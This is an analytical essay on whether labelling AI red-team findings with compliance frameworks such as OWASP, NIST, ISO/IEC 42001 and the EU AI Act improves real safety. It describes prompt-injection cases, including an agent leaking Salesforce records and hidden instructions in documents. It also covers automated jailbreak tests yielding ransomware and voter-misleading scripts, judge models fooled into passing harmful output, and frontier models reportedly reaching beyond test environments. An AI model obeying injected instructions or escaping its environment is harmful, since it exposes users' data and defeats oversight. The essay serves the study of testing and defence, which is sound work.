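# Does mapping AI red-team findings onto compliance frameworks make deployed AI safer?

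## Red teaming, certificates and the problem of decoupling

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking or provoking it to find its failures before others do. A finding is a record of one such failure and the conditions under which it occurred. Companies increasingly label their findings with entries from compliance frameworks, which are published lists of requirements, controls or risk categories against which organisations judge themselves or outsiders judge them. This labelling is usually called mapping, though vendors also sell it as a "crosswalk". Companies then show the labelled findings to regulators, auditors and buyers as evidence that they are controlling their AI's risks.

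In one simple case, researchers at the security firm Zenity attacked a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up records and act on them. The agent ran on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and they got it to output complete records from Salesforce, where many firms keep their customers' details, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. They used prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an order although nobody with authority gave it. Based on a later CX Today article, the target seems to have been a replica of a company's agent, not a live one. Microsoft confirmed that this particular injection no longer works, but Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar ones.

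A red team could file this failure under at least five headings. Dreadnode's *Compliance*, the documentation of a firm that sells red-teaming software, describes a scheme that has places for it under Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure in one list of AI risks, a prompt-injection technique in a catalogue of attacks, privacy leakage in Google's security framework for AI, and the Measure function of a US government framework. (The headings are an illustration; what Zenity released was a video of the attack.) All five labels would be correct, but they would be the same if Microsoft had repaired nothing. The question is whether filing the failure makes the next customer's data less likely to leak, and if so, how.

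Vendors claim that mapping makes AI safer. *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, written by Gautam for HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside hackers, describes compliance staff who cannot use the security staff's findings, so the two groups exchange spreadsheets while repairs wait. Mapping is meant to end these delays and so "reduce real-world AI risk". This is plausible, but Gautam gives no figures for incidents before and after mapping, and adds that mapping is not a certification and does not guarantee compliance.

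### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an attacker would. These exercises tested people and plans as well as equipment. Majumdar and colleagues think their main purpose was to question assumptions, and that AI red teaming has largely dropped this in favour of looking for flaws in models.

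The event that made the term "red teaming" familiar in AI fits their complaint. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting them to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, soon noted that typing clever prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network. It also warned that companies mean such different things by red teaming that a model is not necessarily safe and secure just because it has been red-teamed.

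A deployed AI system consists of a model together with its instructions, tools, data, permissions and filters, and it can fail in many ways that no prompt to the model would reveal. In two such cases, how well the model behaved was irrelevant. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported in July 2026 on a flaw in Dialogflow CX, the platform on which many companies run their support chatbots. Someone who had compromised one chatbot could silently read conversations, impersonate the bot and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same cloud project. In the other case, the security firm SRLabs went through an organisation's online AI agent to reach staff profiles in a system with millions of employee accounts, using a debugging option left switched on in the surrounding web software.

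Agents can also leak data when no one is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents twelve ordinary office and customer-support tasks, with realistic tools and simulated users who wanted nothing improper. None of the agents completed all the scenarios both correctly and safely. They often finished the task but read records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person along the way. An agent's surroundings also matter when there is an attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in spring 2025 that tested 22 models in simulated deployments. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded several times as often as instructions typed directly into the chat. OWASP's *AI security testing* accordingly advises testers to combine AI red teaming with conventional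 security testing of the application.

### Laws, standards and catalogues of attacks

Eight frameworks come up again and again in this field, and they differ a good deal in what they can demand of anyone.

| Framework | What it contains | Standing | What an assessor can issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Security requirements for organisations that handle payment-card data, from a council that the card companies founded | Binding through contracts with banks and card companies | A report on compliance; many smaller firms assess themselves |
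| ISO 27001 | International standard for managing information security | Voluntary, though customers often insist on it | A certificate for the organisation's management system |
| SOC 2 | Criteria of the American accountants' institute for a service company's controls | Voluntary, though customers often insist on it | An accountant's report, strictly an attestation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard for managing the development and use of AI | Voluntary | A certificate for the organisation's management system |
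| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance from the US standards institute under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Voluntary | Nothing |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten categories of risk in software that uses language models, from a non-profit security community | Reference list | Nothing |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI, from a US non-profit | Reference list | Nothing |
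| EU AI Act | Duties that grow with the risk of the use to which people put an AI system | Law | For some high-risk systems an outside body's certificate; for others the provider declares conformity itself |

A company can break the AI Act or fail an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot comply with MITRE ATLAS or the OWASP lists, because they contain no requirements. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) classes the NIST framework as guidance and ATLAS as a knowledge base. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) instead groups NIST, OWASP, MITRE, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 under one heading about compliance with standards, and describes conformity to them as "a defensible basis for determining compliance". That makes little sense for OWASP and MITRE. Five logos on a red-team report may therefore represent one law,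 one auditable standard, one piece of voluntary guidance and two reference lists.

A framework is certifiable when its requirements are specific enough for an assessor to compare them with evidence and sign a formal statement that the evidence meets them. Any such statement is a certificate in the broad sense, including a SOC 2 report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, specifically whether it has and follows a procedure for identifying and treating risks. An organisation can earn the certificate without anyone having established whether a given chatbot leaks customer records.

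### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied for half a century how a formal practice can flourish while doing little for its purpose. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt many of their rules, departments and procedures because law, the professions and public opinion regard them as proper. Having them attracts support and can help an organisation answer a charge of negligence, whether or not they help with the work. The standard explanation had been that these structures coordinate work efficiently, but researchers kept finding organisations whose staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan's observation that "Affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services" could also apply to mapping red-team findings onto compliance frameworks.

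General rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would put the misfit on record. So the organisation keeps its formal structure somewhat separate from its daily work, avoids evaluating results, and relies on everyone's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. They argued that accrediting agencies and government departments go along with it because they too find it easier to accept a credential at face value than to inspect. Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud or necessarily harmful, since people who feel bound to keep up appearances may work hard behind the scenes to make things run. They took no position on whether society gains or loses overall.

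Later research distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule on paper but does not carry it out. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if people smoke underneath it. Westphal and Zajac documented the same thing among large US corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Under pressure to show control over their managers, some of these corporations announced programmes to buy back their own shares and then did not follow through.

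Means-ends decoupling occurs when people follow a rule but don't get the intended result, as when a sick worker sees a doctor, receives the accepted treatment and stays sick. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this had become the more common and consequential form of decoupling, because outside pressure now forces organisations to do what their policies promise even where nobody can tell whether it works. They expected this to make internal structures increasingly complicated, lead to endless reform and divert resources from organisations' core goals.

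Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) apply both ideas to AI red teaming in *Organization Matters*. They argue that companies have reason to keep damaging results quiet, which encourages them to adopt safety policies without matching practice. And when tests are hard to evaluate, effort may go into following the process without reducing real risks. They interviewed 17 practitioners in China, but they draw this argument from organisational theory and present it before the interviews, so it is better read as a prediction than as a finding.

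The two forms of decoupling call for different checks. If a company's policy promises a red-team test before every release and nobody runs the tests, an auditor can discover this quickly by asking for the records. If the company runs every test and files every finding but its system leaks as much information as before, the records will be in order, and only a fresh attack or data from actual use can expose the problem. Stricter auditing may even make this second problem worse by drawing testers towards attacks that are easy to document.

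Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging the product. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one in court, which is much harder to do with a high-school graduate. A chatbot seems closer to the graduate, because its responses can vary even when the prompt does not. In January 2026, more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated applications in Singapore. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that ran the event, notes that identical prompts sometimes produced a leak and sometimes a refusal. A buyer who tries a chatbot a few times and sees no problem has therefore learned rather little about its safety.

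### The chain from finding to outcome

Four links connect a red-team test to the public: the finding, the framework entry someone files it under, the certificate an assessor issues based partly on such entries, and the outcome for the system's users.

The customer-service agent shows how mapping a finding onto a framework can lose information. A good finding includes the exact attack, the model version, the records the agent had permission to read, the language of the conversation and the number of attempts, because these details can change the result. In the Singapore exercise, attacks that exploited the way an application processes individual characters succeeded in about 22% of attempts in English and 53% in regional languages, while appeals to authority and social custom did better in English. The entry "Sensitive Information Disclosure" omits all these details, and it applies equally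 to an agent that reveals one order number and to one that reveals the whole database. An assessor may then sign off after seeing that the company tests for disclosure and has a repair procedure, even though nobody has repeated the attack. A month later the company may connect the agent to a new set of records, which could change the result again.

Safety can also improve when nobody maps or files a finding. For example, an engineer who removes an agent's permission to read other customers' records protects those customers. Mapping adds to safety only to the extent that it makes such repairs more frequent, faster or better targeted, which it may well do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes teams that draw up their list of planned attacks from NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, then record each run, failure, repair and repeat test against it, so that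 unrepaired failures stand out. A team can also use a framework to find what it forgot to try, and OWASP wants testers to report untested categories as findings in their own right. The drawback is the diversion of resources that Bromley and Powell predicted, since time spent labelling and reporting is not spent attacking or repairing the system.

Deciding between these possibilities requires a measure of safety that is independent of the paperwork. Researchers on corporate social responsibility have the same problem, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges them to shift from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how the programmes affect the environment and society. For a deployed AI system, the natural measure is how often incidents occur, and how much harm they do, for a given amount of use. Counting incidents alone could mislead, because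 a company that goes from ten leaks a year of a hundred records each to five leaks of a thousand records each has halved its incidents but exposed five times as many records. Crediting the mapping rather than the earlier red teaming would also require comparing companies that test equally hard but differ in whether they map their findings.

Incident counts miss undetected attacks. An attacker who used the Dialogflow flaw to read conversations silently would have left the count at zero, and a company that improves its monitoring will seem to get worse. Testers therefore often use the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that succeed, but this depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were. It can also make a broken system look safe, because an agent that breaks down before it reaches the sensitive step leaks nothing. Baek and colleagues left such cases out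 of the safety score and tracked separately how often they occurred. Compliance reports add coverage, the share of a framework's categories in which at least one test took place. Coverage can reach 100% even if no flaw is fixed, and Dreadnode, which displays it as a progress bar, tells customers to hold a model back if coverage is low or attacks succeed too often.

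## What frameworks and laws ask of adversarial testing

A framework can require a company to run adversarial tests, document them, achieve a certain result, or fix the flaws the tests expose. A company that only has to test and document can record many successful attacks on its product, sell it unchanged, and still comply.

In the table below, the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide for developers of the most advanced models, and the White House accord is an agreement that six American AI companies signed in September 2026. The AI Act has several rows because its articles cover different products and take effect on different dates.

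| Instrument | Run a test? | Document it? | Reach a result? | Fix flaws? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (high-risk systems) | Yes, before sale | Yes | Yes, resilience to attack | Yes, as far as resilience requires | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 5 (sexual images without consent, child abuse material) | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, safeguards that reliably prevent the output | Yes, after observed or reported misuse | Law since 2 December 2026 |
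| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Yes, adversarial | Yes | No fixed level | Yes, by mitigating systemic risks | Law since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, risk the company deems acceptable | Yes, if the risk is otherwise unacceptable | Voluntary |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Suggested | Suggested | The company's own risk tolerance | Suggested, but it may accept the risk | Voluntary |
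| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, but not necessarily by attack | Yes | Criteria the company sets | If the flaw breaches a requirement | Voluntary, certifiable |
| OWASP Top 10 | Advised | No | No | Advised | Reference list |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | No | Lists possible mitigations | Reference list |
| White House accord | Outside assessment of controls | Reports to the board | Controls that work | Yes | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 |

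### EU rules for AI systems

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a secure product. It applies to high-risk systems, which are mainly AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they work or what they produce. The article also lists several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover it.

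The article sets no maximum attack success rate. Defences must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a 2% success rate might be acceptable for a system that reveals opening hours but not for one that reveals medical files. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard such provisions are to implement. It is meant to help the people now writing standards and benchmarks, who will have to define "resilient" in terms a tester can measure.

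The duty to test comes from Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and keep signed and dated test reports in the technical documentation. Article 9 does not require adversarial tests, but providers would probably need them to show that a system is resilient to attack.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

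Even after those dates, the rules will generally not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A provider may keep selling new units of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If removing a flaw takes a significant redesign, the provider would have to bring the whole system into compliance, which could encourage it to leave the flaw alone or patch around it.

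Article 15 would probably not apply to the customer-service agent that leaked Salesforce records, because looking up a customer's order is not one of the high-risk uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does apply when such an agent handles personal data. Since 2018, the regulation has required companies to secure that data, including, where appropriate, by regularly testing whether their security measures work.

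Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned any AI system, high-risk or not, that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers who never intended such output still break the ban if it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. Under the amending law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

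Here a red-team finding bears directly on whether the product is legal. If testers can repeatedly produce the banned images with an ordinary prompt, they have evidence that the outcome is reproducible and the safeguards are weak. Testing for child abuse material puts testers at legal risk, so the preamble lists red teaming to check compliance among the legitimate activities that the ban should not prevent, where national law provides a defence.

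### EU rules for the most advanced models

Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models so capable that their failures could do damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. Their providers must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). A recital calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market, and allows either the provider's own staff or independent outsiders to do the testing (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

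These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The original timetable, in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, delayed only the article on fines for model providers, until August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement starts the same month and can include demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering its recall. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

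Article 55 does not specify how good the testers must be or what result should stop a release. The Code of Practice goes further on both points. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, and must match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse it, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. A few hours of improvised prompting would therefore be a poor test of a model that well-funded criminals might use.

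Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company may go without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety measures. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may be testing its filters more than the model behind them.

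The Code also connects testing to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises a measure under which signatories base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable. A bad enough finding should therefore stop a launch, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies could get the same result and make opposite decisions. CSET points out that red teaming is only one of the evaluation methods the Code gives as examples. Article 55 still requires some form of adversarial testing.

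The larger gap is between models and deployed systems. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Evaluations must take account of how people are expected to use the model, but nobody has to attack each company's chatbot with its particular tools and permissions. Two of the failures described earlier, the Dialogflow flaw and the debugging option left on at SRLabs' target, were in the software around the model. The EU's explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing is now in force for a small number of models, while its general security duties for high-risk systems are still a year or more away.

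### Guidance, management standards and attack lists

The NIST framework calls for an AI system's security and resilience to be "evaluated and documented". NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI (AI 600-1) adds about 200 suggested actions, including red teaming to assess resilience against attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and regular checks that security measures remain effective. The profile also recommends that organisations analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them.

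Organisations can follow this guidance and still leave a flaw in place. The framework allows them to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and to judge what remains against their own risk tolerance. This is reasonable for guidance that has to suit both a hospital and a games company. But it means a buyer who sees the label "NIST Measure 2.7" on a finding can infer only that someone evaluated security. The buyer would have to ask for the record of the response to learn what the organisation did about the finding.

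ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because an auditor can check its requirements. An organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, audit itself and correct any "nonconformity" (a failure to meet a requirement). One of the standard's listed controls is to define and document how the organisation verifies and validates its AI systems, and by what criteria. The organisation may use red teaming or other methods for this, and it may leave out a listed control if it can justify the omission. A successful attack is a nonconformity only if it shows that a requirement was not met. An attack that extracts customer records would qualify if the organisation's own rules forbid releasing a system that leaks them, but not if the rules only require a test before release and the organisation ran it. Some newer private schemes, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, require regular technical testing for certification.

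The OWASP and MITRE lists are more useful to the tester than to the assessor. OWASP's entry on prompt injection recommends regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. This is good advice for anyone whose agent can open customer records. MITRE's ATLAS also lists defences that might hinder the attacks it catalogues.

### The White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI instead signed a two-page voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones:

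- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company remedies the issues it identifies.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company remedies the issues.

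The accord thus calls for repairs twice, which is more than many certifiable standards do. It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments, so the companies had recently seen what an unfixed issue could lead to. But it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

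After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce a process for implementing the internal controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

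The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, which is a little odd. They could meet the deadline by spending that month either probing the models, much as the assessors now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic do, or reviewing documents. Three major proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to the newsletter Transformer.

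### The legal rewards for conformity

Companies have reasons to collect framework labels even where no law requires them. In the EU, the strongest is the presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a provider this presumption. The 2026 amending law makes clear that signing the Code of Practice does not either, though companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

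The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, provides a second way to comply. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The rule, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, does not change the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. This option may help because the Cyber Resilience Act is more explicit than Article 15 about repairs. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must fix new ones without delay.

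American states reward conformity with security frameworks through the courts. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". The law lists six such frameworks, the first three from NIST. The defence is an affirmative one, so the business has to raise and prove it. It applies only after a breach, and it depends on the programme the business had, even though that programme did not prevent the breach.

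This is sensible in principle, because no security programme stops every attack, and a firm that took reasonable care should not pay as if it had taken none. But it depends on the framework being a good measure of reasonable care, and Choi argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that NIST's is not. Standards normally make practice uniform, whereas NIST's recent frameworks for cybersecurity and AI avoid concrete metrics and outcomes and leave organisations to govern themselves. A court that adopts such a framework as the legal standard of care therefore lets firms govern themselves, though it may believe it has adopted a technical rule.

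Choi supports this with NIST's history. In 1965 Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal computing standards. In the first ten years it published only 27, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and regional codes. It published another 97 in the next decade, but its influence on software then faded. Almost none of the standards from either decade remain in force. When NIST returned to the field after 2013, it offered voluntary frameworks. Choi takes this retreat as strong evidence that software practice is too varied for one central standard, and concludes that there may be no single "reasonable" way to build software for courts to enforce.

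Other legal scholars whom Choi cites are divided. McGeveran sees broad agreement among security experts on the core of a duty to protect data, and sees a sign of it in how NIST's cybersecurity framework coexists with industry standards. Tschider finds that the flexibility of such frameworks makes it very difficult for courts to decide whether a firm's practices were reasonable. For AI red teaming, Choi's doubts seem justified. "Evaluated and documented" could describe a month of expert attacks or an afternoon with a list of old prompts, and a judge could not tell from the framework which was enough. The guidance could still help a court decide the narrower question of whether a risk was foreseeable. Since NIST's profile names prompt injection, a company would struggle to argue in 2026 that nobody could have foreseen it.

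Under Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The state's attorney general must also give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time.

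## How a finding becomes a compliance record

A company that wants to use one of these defences, or to satisfy an auditor, needs a record of its tests. Several vendors sell software that produces this record almost as fast as it runs the attacks. The software attacks the system, and a judge scores each response. The software then attaches framework labels, pools the results by category, calculates a coverage figure or a pass mark, and exports a report. Each step omits some of the evidence, so the reader of the report sees only part of it, although the full evidence usually stays in a database.

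*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one such test from start to finish. The three authors work for Dreadnode and used its software to attack Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. The operator described the aims in plain English, and an AI agent chose the attacks, wrote the code and ran it. The agent pursued 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware, in 674 attack runs. Each run was a series of attempts at one goal with one strategy, and the agent made 7,727 attempts in all. The test took about three hours, and the findings came out already labelled.

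### The judge's score

The judge in an automated test is usually another language model. In the Llama Scout test, one model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results. The judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for how fully the target went along with the attack. According to Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, a score of at least 0.9 makes a finding critical, 0.7 high, 0.5 medium and 0.3 low. Severity also depends on the kind of harm. Dheekonda and colleagues cap bias findings at high, so a job description in gendered language scored 1.0 but was not rated critical.

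This severity rating mostly measures how fully the model did what the attacker asked. A chatbot with no tools and an agent with access to a customer database can get the same rating for the same response, though the agent could do far more damage. Dreadnode acknowledges that the same score might be critical for a model that gives medical advice and medium for a creative writing tool, and it lets operators change the rating by hand.

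Operators can also correct the judge's verdict. Dreadnode warns that the judge may hallucinate, overestimate severity or misclassify a finding. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which modest changes to the style of responses shifted the share of harmful responses that such a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In the same work, deliberate manipulation in extreme cases led a judge to pass every harmful response as safe.

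The Llama Scout test produced 573 findings. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about 19 hours to check three hours of attacks. The edit function can also make the product look safer than it is. An operator who changes a jailbreak (a response in which the model drops its safety rules) to a refusal lowers the attack success rate and alters the compliance mapping, and doesn't have to give a reason. Palo Alto Networks, which sells similar software, also recalculates the success rate when a user overrules the judge.

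The reported attack success rate depends on what the software counts as a success. Dheekonda and colleagues report a rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, yet 253 of the 674 runs, or 37.5%, ended in a refusal. Both figures can be correct because the dashboard counts any run that scores at least 0.3 as a success. Dreadnode describes that score as minimal compliance. Of the 674 runs, 573 reached it, but only 421 ended in a full or partial jailbreak, so the software must have counted at least 152 refusals as successes. The rate would be 59.5% if only full jailbreaks counted.

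Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines success rate differently, as the share of individual attempts that achieve the goal. A run that achieves the goal on its tenth attempt and then stops has a 10% success rate by this definition, but the dashboard counts it as a complete success. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* leaves out attacks that end in errors, while Dreadnode's dashboard divides by all attack runs, so a target that often crashes could look safer on Dreadnode's dashboard.

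Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of success rates fail for reasons like these. The rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to measure its quantity accurately. Otherwise, the comparison is like one between a new treatment's two-year survival rate and the old treatment's three-year rate. A buyer with reports from two vendors would need to know the judge, the set of attacks and the counting rule behind each figure, which can't be worked out from a single percentage.

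### Labels that come with the attack

Labelling requires almost no knowledge of what happened in the test. Dreadnode's software has a preset list of labels for each type of attack and adds them to every finding from that attack. Suppose a tester wants a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and uses Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method that tries many variants of a prompt and drops the unpromising ones. The software labels the finding with System Prompt Leakage from OWASP, direct prompt injection from MITRE ATLAS, input manipulation from Google's framework and Measure from NIST.

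All four labels can be right because the frameworks classify the same event by different criteria, such as the risk, the attacker's technique or the organisation's own tasks. AATMF's *One framework. All the standards*, the website of a catalogue of 240 attack techniques, advertises this as an advantage: "a single finding speaks every language". But the four labels come from one test, so anyone who adds up filled entries will count that test four times.

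A single label can also cover very different findings. For the Llama Scout test, Dheekonda and colleagues list only five labels, all about prompt injection, jailbreaks, manipulated input or risk measurement. The findings included ransomware, a robocall script directing voters to the wrong polling places, and the job description in gendered language. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell these findings apart, though each needs a different fix and probably a different person to make it.

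HackerOne is a little more selective because it automatically labels only accepted findings, which should keep out some of a judge model's errors. Gautam also recognises that a label can lose information. If an injection spreads through a chain of tools and a tester files it under a traditional category for web software, the record "loses critical context about how the system actually failed". HackerOne therefore uses OWASP's newer lists for language models and agents. These have better headings, but a heading such as "tool misuse" still doesn't identify the tool, the data it reached or the permissions that made the attack possible.

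Some labels are wrong. *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, the documentation of another testing tool, lists a check for leaks between user sessions under the AI Act's ban on live remote biometric identification. That ban covers systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. The check tests whether a chatbot shows one customer another's conversation, which would be a serious privacy problem, but passing it is no evidence that a company complies with the ban.

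*Compliance and Standards*, a chapter of an online red-teaming handbook, includes a script that assigns compliance labels by searching each failed test's name for keywords. One keyword is "dan", after a well-known jailbreak, so a test with "dangerous" in its name would also match. One of the script's two sample findings, an attack disguised with Base64 encoding, matches no keyword and goes to manual review, even though the script contains a list of controls for that kind of attack. For every finding, the script prints the heading "Violated Controls" and recommends output filtering. The script is a teaching example, and commercial tools are surely better, but it can produce an official-looking audit report without any information about the deployed system.

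*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), written for NIST, addresses what a correct label asserts, though for mappings between documents and not for red-team findings. It defines a crosswalk as a statement that two concepts are related, without specifying how. If a crosswalk links one standard's control on identity governance to another's control on account management, the two could be equivalent, or one could be part of the other or a prerequisite for it. Users have to read both documents to find out. NIST also offers stricter formats that specify the relationship. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls, uses one of these to give each link to the NIST AI framework a type and a number for its strength.

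The labels on red-team findings are crosswalks in this loose sense, and the missing relationship matters because the same finding can count for or against the company. A successful attack labeled "Measure" is evidence that the company measures its risks, but the same attack labeled "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is evidence that its product leaks. A filled entry in either framework shows only that someone tested something relevant. To show that the company meets a requirement, an assessor would also need to know what the requirement is, what result would satisfy it, and whether the test was hard enough to tell. OWASP's Top 10 doesn't state requirements because it is only a reference list.

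### How pooling hides a weakness

After labelling, the software adds up the results in each category. The open-source testing tool ai-blackteam calculates a block rate, the share of attack attempts that fail, and turns it into a rating. On its published scale, 90% or more is a PASS, 60–89% is ELEVATED, 30–59% is PARTIAL and anything lower is a FAIL.

Suppose a company uses this scale to test an assistant that reads documents for its staff. The testers make 1,000 attempts at prompt injection. In 950, they type the malicious instruction directly into the chat, and 10 succeed. In the other 50, they hide the instruction in a document the assistant reads, and 20 succeed.

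| Type of injection | Attempts | Successes | Block rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed directly | 950 | 10 | 98.9% | PASS |
| Hidden in a document | 50 | 20 | 60% | ELEVATED |
| Both, pooled as "Prompt Injection" | 1,000 | 30 | 97% | PASS |

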